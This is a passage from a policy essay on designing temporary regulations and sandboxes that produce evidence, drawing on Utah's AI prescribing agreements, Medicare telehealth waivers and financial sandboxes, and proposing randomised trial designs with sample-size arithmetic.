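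### What the financial sandboxes showed

Finance has the longest record of regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (2017) reported in its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* that it received 146 applications to the first two rounds of its sandbox and accepted 50, and that 41 firms went on to test. About 90 percent of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and most of those that had tested under a restricted licence later got a full one. Each firm needed an exit plan for closing its test without harming customers.

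*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of the programme, found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after they entered, compared with firms that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent (for example, from 10 percent to 15 percent). The researchers thought admission reassured investors about the firm and reduced their uncertainty over how regulators would treat it.

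The regulator chose the firms, so it may have picked some that investors would have backed anyway. Even if admission to the sandbox caused the whole increase in funding, funding doesn't measure consumer safety. Investors want a firm to grow, and a firm can grow by selling something harmful. Cerebral, for example, attracted plenty of investment while it was pushing up its stimulant prescriptions. If admission to an AI sandbox also reassures investors, the regulator has reason to be careful about whom it admits, because firms will receive the money before the sandbox produces results.

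Utah's agreement with Doctronic bars the company from advertising its participation without approval from the state's AI office and states that participation is not an endorsement.

### Whether sandboxes teach regulators or become exemptions

Supporters argue that regulators can learn from a supervised test what they could not learn by writing rules in advance. Doctronic's first months fit this argument well. The state found an unwanted liability disclaimer, removed two drugs, tightened the conditions for reducing supervision, hired outside evaluators, and set a numerical standard for Legion that Doctronic never had. Under a general waiver, officials would have had no contract to amend.

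However, much of this learning came from critics and from reading documents, and some of it could have happened before launch. The licensing board could have questioned flecainide in 2025 if anyone had consulted it.

Utah's first agreement suggests the same thing. In December 2024 the office signed it with ElizaChat, whose app supports teenagers' mental health. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period in which the company could correct the app if it began providing therapy that requires a licence. With the office's support, legislators passed a law on mental health chatbots in the session that ended the following March, about three months after the agreement was signed. Negotiating the agreement may well have helped the office write a better law, but the law can't have depended on the results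 of a finished test.

The programmes that have finished give only limited support to sceptics' expectation that temporary relief will become permanent for whoever gets it. Most British firms left the sandbox for an ordinary licence, and American drone companies moved from individual exemptions to a general rule. Utah, by contrast, does not yet have an ordinary licence for an AI system that prescribes, so when Doctronic's test period ends, the state will have to stop the service, extend the test or write a new rule. Boyd's slides for the licensing board list options for that rule, including an AI licence modelled on doctors' training, with a monitored "digital residency".

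The drone exemptions also led to a looser rule for everyone, with little evidence about accidents. An AI sandbox could have the same result if it measures demand and convenience well but harm poorly. So far, Doctronic's reports are strongest on how often doctors agree with the system, which is easier to count than patient outcomes.

In Utah, regulatory flexibility has so far grown more by spreading to new companies and riskier tasks than by any single test outlasting its term. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* counted three agreements in January 2026, including one with Dentacor to help diagnose dental conditions. By October there were at least seven, and Boyd had asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals. The state went from allowing AI to renew prescriptions to allowing it to write initial ones in nine months, before publishing robust evidence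 that AI renewals improve health.

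## How to write a temporary rule that produces evidence

Congress extended the Medicare telehealth waivers without deciding beforehand which results would end them or make them permanent. Utah also didn't decide this before it let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions.

*Experimental Rules* (Gubler, 2014) describes an alternative, the experimental rule, which ends automatically and which an agency writes expressly to generate data to help choose a long-run policy. Gubler finds that agencies rarely adopt such rules, either because interest groups value a temporary rule less or because an experimental one costs more to adopt. Drafting one means choosing the default, the end date, the data users must report, the results that will count, the evaluator and how to wind the rule down.

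### The default and the date

The usual default is for the old rule to return when the temporary one expires. Opponents accept a trial more readily if they know this will happen, according to *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021). The prospect of losing the temporary rule also gives the people who benefit from it a reason to supply evidence, but only if they believe the old rule will return. Medicare paid for telehealth visits made during both lapses, so clinics can reasonably expect the same next time.

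A permission that continues until officials end it avoids a sudden cutoff but, like China's interim measures on generative AI, sets no deadline for a review. Where many people already depend on a flexibility, a narrower permission that takes effect at expiry seems better than either a cutoff or an open-ended rule. For example, existing patients could keep their remote prescriber while new patients would need an in-person examination. Legislators can write this fallback into the first extension, when they have time to debate it.

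A rule can also expire after an event instead of on a set date. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) sorts such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. Congress used one in March 2022, when it extended the Medicare waivers until 151 days after the end of the emergency, which had no known end date. Setting a latest possible expiry date would have helped clinics plan.

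Tying expiry to a budget deadline gets the provision a vote, because a spending bill has to pass. Supporters of temporary laws also argue, as Kysar explains, that the official estimate covers such a law's whole cost, while the estimate for a permanent law leaves out costs after the budget period. She replies that Congress can change the baseline or set aside its own offset rules. The main drawback of the practice is that the provision can lapse, as happened twice in Medicare.

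An expiry date set by the budget calendar also has no connection with when evidence will be ready. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) recommends the shortest period that gives reasonably representative estimates. A plausible three-year timetable might allow a year of use, six months to see what happens to patients, six months to collect and analyse the records, six months for a decision and six months' notice. Congress can still put such an extension in a spending bill, as long as it bases the expiry date on the study's timetable.

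### What users report, and from when

In 2019 the French Council of State, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of French legal experiments. Ranchordás reports that the council found contradictory aims, badly built samples and measures that authorities had applied to everyone before evaluating them. The council recommended planning data collection before launch and, ideally, gathering similar data on a comparable group outside the experiment.

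The easiest useful data to collect on telehealth is a mark on each claim or prescription showing that it relied on the flexibility and which company was involved. HHS's inspector general had to identify telehealth companies by their billing names, and the DEA's first pharmacy reports on remote prescriptions will not arrive until 2028. A mark adds little work because the clinic is already filling in the form. Blood pressure readings or symptom scores take more work to collect, so a rule could require them only from large providers or for a random sample of patients.

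Reporting requirements may lead small clinics to stop offering the service to avoid the paperwork, which would reduce access and leave an unrepresentative group to study. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, also warns in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) that the Paperwork Reduction Act can constrain surveys of ten or more parties. Health records raise privacy questions too. These are reasons to require little data, but collection should start on the day the permission takes effect.

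Legislators who postpone an AI law could still start its reporting duties on the original date. Companies could register their high-risk systems and count complaints from then on, while the more expensive duties are delayed until technical standards are ready. Regulators would then have some record of the period before those duties began to compare with the period after.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

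Suppose n patients use a service and none suffers serious harm. The true rate of serious harm, p, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the highest rate consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
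| --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic's system can leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in a drug group. Even if all 250 went perfectly, the true rate of serious harm could still be 1 patient in 83. Much lower rates matter for a popular service, because 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 people harmed in every million renewals.

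The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm. If half go unreported, the ceiling for 250 cases doubles to 2.4 percent. It assumes too that the early cases resemble the later ones, which they won't if a company starts with its easiest patients.

A ceiling on harm does not show whether the new service is worse than the old one, since some people taking blood pressure pills will end up in hospital whoever renews the prescription. That takes a comparison. Suppose that 1 percent of patients suffer harm under ordinary care and officials want to know whether the new service raises this to 1.5 percent. By convention, a study accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference. The standard formula then gives the number of people in each group:

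n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 7,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. For example, telling 1 percent from 1.25 percent would take about 28,000 in each group. A drafter should do this arithmetic before choosing an expiry date. If the service will never have enough users, the drafter should measure a more common outcome, such as missed doses, instead of serious harm, and officials should not describe the result as proof of safety.

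### Rules by lot and rules in stages

Large groups don't help if they differ from the start, as patients who chose video and patients who went to a clinic did. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments should more often assign legal rules at random, as drug trials assign treatments. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on things nobody recorded, such as how severe a patient's depression is.

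One example is a test by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. From May 2005 to August 2007, it lifted some restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000 index. The SEC ranked the companies by trading volume within each market and took every third one. The restrictions cut short selling by about 8 percent but did not change the gap between buying and selling prices. The test could not easily show whether the restrictions steady a market during a crash.

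Drafters also have to decide what to randomise. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest the smallest unit at which the two groups don't affect each other. Different speed limits for individual drivers on one road would change how everyone drove, so a test should assign limits by district. Using larger units shrinks the sample, because a study of 20 districts has only 20 independent units, however many drivers live in them.

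Staggered introduction is a milder version. Everyone eventually comes under the new rule, but a lottery decides who goes first, and analysts compare early groups with those still waiting. This suits a policy that officials already expect to apply to everyone. The same method works for withdrawing a flexibility. When states ended their pandemic licence waivers on different dates, researchers could measure how many patients lost touch with their doctors, although the states had chosen their dates themselves rather than by lottery. The comparison ends once the last group joins, so harms that take years to appear will probably go unmeasured.

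An agency may need explicit legal authority to gather evidence this way. The SEC later planned to put 1,460 randomly chosen stocks into two test groups with different limits on trading fees. The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, struck down the pilot, noting that its purpose was "to gather data" rather than to try out a new regulation. According to Sherry (2020), in *Court vacates SEC’s NMS transaction fee pilot*, one judge who agreed with the result still thought the agency could run pilots without specific permission from Congress. The SEC did not try again. In 2022 it proposed concrete rule changes instead (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

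The decision was based on the SEC's own statute, so it does not necessarily bind Medicare or the DEA. But it would be safer for Congress to authorise the test in the same law that grants the flexibility. Congress has done this before, in a 2003 Medicare law that required randomised trials of programmes for chronic illness, including one in which nurses telephoned high-risk patients.

### Triggers, evaluators and exits

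Abramowicz and colleagues also propose "self-executing" experiments, in which the law sets out in advance what each result will do. A good result might automatically extend the flexibility, and a bad one might end it. Legislators who disagree about the facts can both vote for the test, because each side expects the result to support its view. The American Medical Association and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, for example, disagree mostly about whether telehealth saves money, which a trial could help settle. Kysar observes that lobbying often keeps lawmakers from using what they have learned, which is another argument for automatic triggers.

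A trigger has to use a measure simple enough to write into a law, and a company can learn to satisfy a simple measure. If the measure were the share of AI renewals that doctors approve, a company could score well by referring every difficult case to a doctor. The rule may also produce results that nobody foresaw. A trigger should therefore change the default but leave legislators free to override it.

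Choosing an evaluator means balancing knowledge against independence. The agency running the scheme understands the data but has a stake in the answer. The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals also had a stake, because they were its employees. The French Council of State would accept an inspectorate, a ministry's evaluation committee or a panel of scientists and administrators, among others. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest a specialist government office, like the firms that run drug trials for pharmaceutical companies.

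An independent evaluator is not enough if politicians act before the evaluation is finished. In 2012 the Netherlands deregulated dental prices nationwide as an "experiment". Ranchordás describes how political pressure ended it early, when the regulator's preliminary evaluation was still too limited to show whether deregulation would work. The experiment also had no comparison group, so a longer trial might not have shown much.

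How the flexibility ends should depend on why it is ending. If it is simply expiring, clinics need more notice than the month or more ahead that they book appointments, and new patients can lose access before existing ones. If the evidence shows harm, the rule should stop new users at once and give existing patients only enough time to find other care. A slow exit also gives its opponents time to organise.

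### A design for Medicare's mental health visits

Congress has repeatedly postponed the in-person requirement for mental health telehealth at home, which is now due to start when the waivers expire on 31 December 2027. If Congress started the requirement in only half the country, it could find out whether the rule prevents unneeded treatment or just keeps patients away from care.

The law could use the same roughly 3,400 local hospital areas as MedPAC's researchers. Officials would pair areas with similar populations and telehealth use, then choose one from each pair by lottery. From 1 January 2028, the requirement would apply to patients living in the chosen areas and remain suspended elsewhere. Because it would depend on the patient's home address, clinicians couldn't avoid it by moving their offices.

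Medicare claims already record visits, emergency care and hospital admissions, so clinics would have little to report. Unneeded treatment is harder to detect from claims, so auditors would check a random sample of patient records in each group. They would need about 680 records per group to distinguish a 10 percent rate of unneeded treatment from a 15 percent rate.

Medicare also has enough patients to study the rarer outcomes. If a tenth of its 6.7 million telehealth users in 2024 received mental health care, each group would have about 335,000 people, or 200 per area. Patients in the same area tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction is to multiply the required number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per area and r measures how alike they are. If r is 0.02, the 7,700 from the earlier example becomes about 38,000.

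The test would run through 2028, and an outside evaluator would report by October 2029. The law would set the consequences in advance.

| Result in the areas with the requirement | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Less unneeded treatment, and no rise in emergency care or fall in needed visits | The requirement starts everywhere after six months' notice |
| No less unneeded treatment | The requirement ends everywhere |
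| Less unneeded treatment, but patients also lose needed care | Both arrangements continue for one more year while Congress decides |

The last row leaves the decision with Congress because no trial can determine how much lost care is acceptable to prevent a given amount of waste. The second row puts the burden of proof on the requirement, but a drafter more worried about fraud could reverse that.

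Clinicians who treat patients in many areas might stop offering video visits altogether to avoid working under two sets of rules. This would make the two groups look more alike than they should, so the evaluator would need to check for it.

### A design for AI prescription renewals

A sandbox for AI prescription renewals could keep Utah's first step, in which doctors check 250 prescriptions in each drug group. The doctors should work for the evaluator and record their own decision before they see the system's, so that it can't influence them.

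In the next stage, patients who consent would enter a lottery. Half would get the system's decision immediately, and half would speak to a clinician first. The evaluator would follow both groups for six months through insurance and hospital records, rather than relying on patients to report bad reactions to the company. With 7,700 people in each group, the evaluator could detect a rise in hospital or emergency visits from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

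| Result | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The data rule out a rise in harm of 0.5 percentage points or more | The state drafts a permanent licence, with continued spot checks |
| One drug group does clearly worse | That group leaves the list and the rest continue |
| The data can't exclude such a rise, but don't show one either | One extension of 12 months to recruit more patients |
| Harm is clearly higher overall | The system stops renewing prescriptions, and a clinician contacts its patients |

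If the company substantially changes its system, the new version should go back to the first stage, because otherwise the results would describe a product that no longer exists. If the agreement ends normally, the last renewals should come at least 90 days before the end date, since no supply lasts longer than that.

A single company might need years to recruit 15,400 patients. States could pool results by running the same trial together or applying the same definitions to several companies. But pooling would hide a bad system among good ones, so it works better for judging AI renewals as a policy than for licensing a particular product. Even the pooled trial would be too small to detect very rare harms. If doctors keep checking 10 percent of renewals after the trial, it will take 300,000 renewals to get 30,000 checked ones.

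### Objections and replies

Treating similar people differently can be unfair, but American courts have generally accepted it when the government has a rational reason, which can include the need for information. Abramowicz and colleagues cite *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), in which Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state to "do nothing or plunge into statewide action". French law similarly allows differences if legislators define the experiment's scope and method of evaluation.

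Ranchordás draws a stricter conclusion from the same principle, arguing that because only what an experiment teaches can justify treating people differently, a badly designed one loses its legal justification as well as its scientific value. Her example is a Dutch scheme that replaced doctoral students' employment contracts with scholarships. Only the University of Groningen joined. Its students felt unequally treated, and the design could not show whether the scholarships had caused any of the results.

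Sandboxes can be criticised for treating firms unequally, because regulators choose which firms take part. France's financial regulator has complained that firms outside a sandbox must follow the full rules while competitors offering comparable services do not. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests opening conditional waivers to every firm that can present evidence, and publicising them widely.

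The objection is harder to answer when one group loses a protection. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that if a government may lawfully apply either rule to everyone, applying one of them to a random half is no worse. This reply will not persuade people who think nobody should bear a risk just to give others information. It is more convincing when officials don't know which rule is safer, and a trial should stop once they do. In the AI design, consent removes much of the problem.

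Uncertainty may also deter investors. ACUS gives the example of companies that buy expensive equipment to meet an experimental rule, which the agency may then change. Critics of American trials of time-of-day electricity prices argued that temporary prices also weakened the evidence, because customers would have bought different appliances if the prices had been permanent.

*Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, which gives more certainty in the long run. Published triggers also give firms a better basis for investment than guessing whether Congress will settle a budget dispute, because a firm can compare its own results with the threshold and estimate its chances. A small firm with few results would still be guessing.

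Evaluating a large programme costs little relative to the programme itself. A $20 million study would add less than 1 percent to the cost CBO expects for the Medicare waivers in fiscal 2027. But for a sandbox with one small company, a full trial could cost more than the product earns. Abramowicz and colleagues expect evaluation costs to fall as governments gain practice, and advise starting with policies that are cheap to test, such as those that apply to a small, well-defined group.

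An emergency is the best reason to issue a temporary rule without a study. In March 2020 officials could not have spent months designing a trial while clinics closed, and Abramowicz and colleagues accept urgency as a valid reason for not running one. That reason weakens with time, so the duty to collect data can begin with the first renewal. A clinic would get its permission immediately and without conditions, but an extension would require the mark on each claim, a named evaluator and a list of the results that matter.

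But "first renewal" needs a definition. HHS renewed the COVID-19 emergency every 90 days, so a reporting duty that began after the first 90 days would have reached hospitals in the spring of 2020. Starting the duty at the first renewal after a year would be more realistic. For Medicare, reporting would then have started in early 2021, a year before Congress ordered its two reports and five years before it required the new billing codes.

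By the time of renewal, everyone has the flexibility, so there is no comparison group without it. Old claims can supply a baseline, and the renewal can assign different conditions at random, as in the Medicare design. People using the flexibility will resist new duties more than they would have at the start, but they want the extension, so legislators can ask for data in return. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) found that governments relied heavily on sunset clauses in their COVID-19 laws. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which published their study, says reviews are central to whether such clauses work. Without data, a reviewer at the expiry date can do little more than approve another extension.
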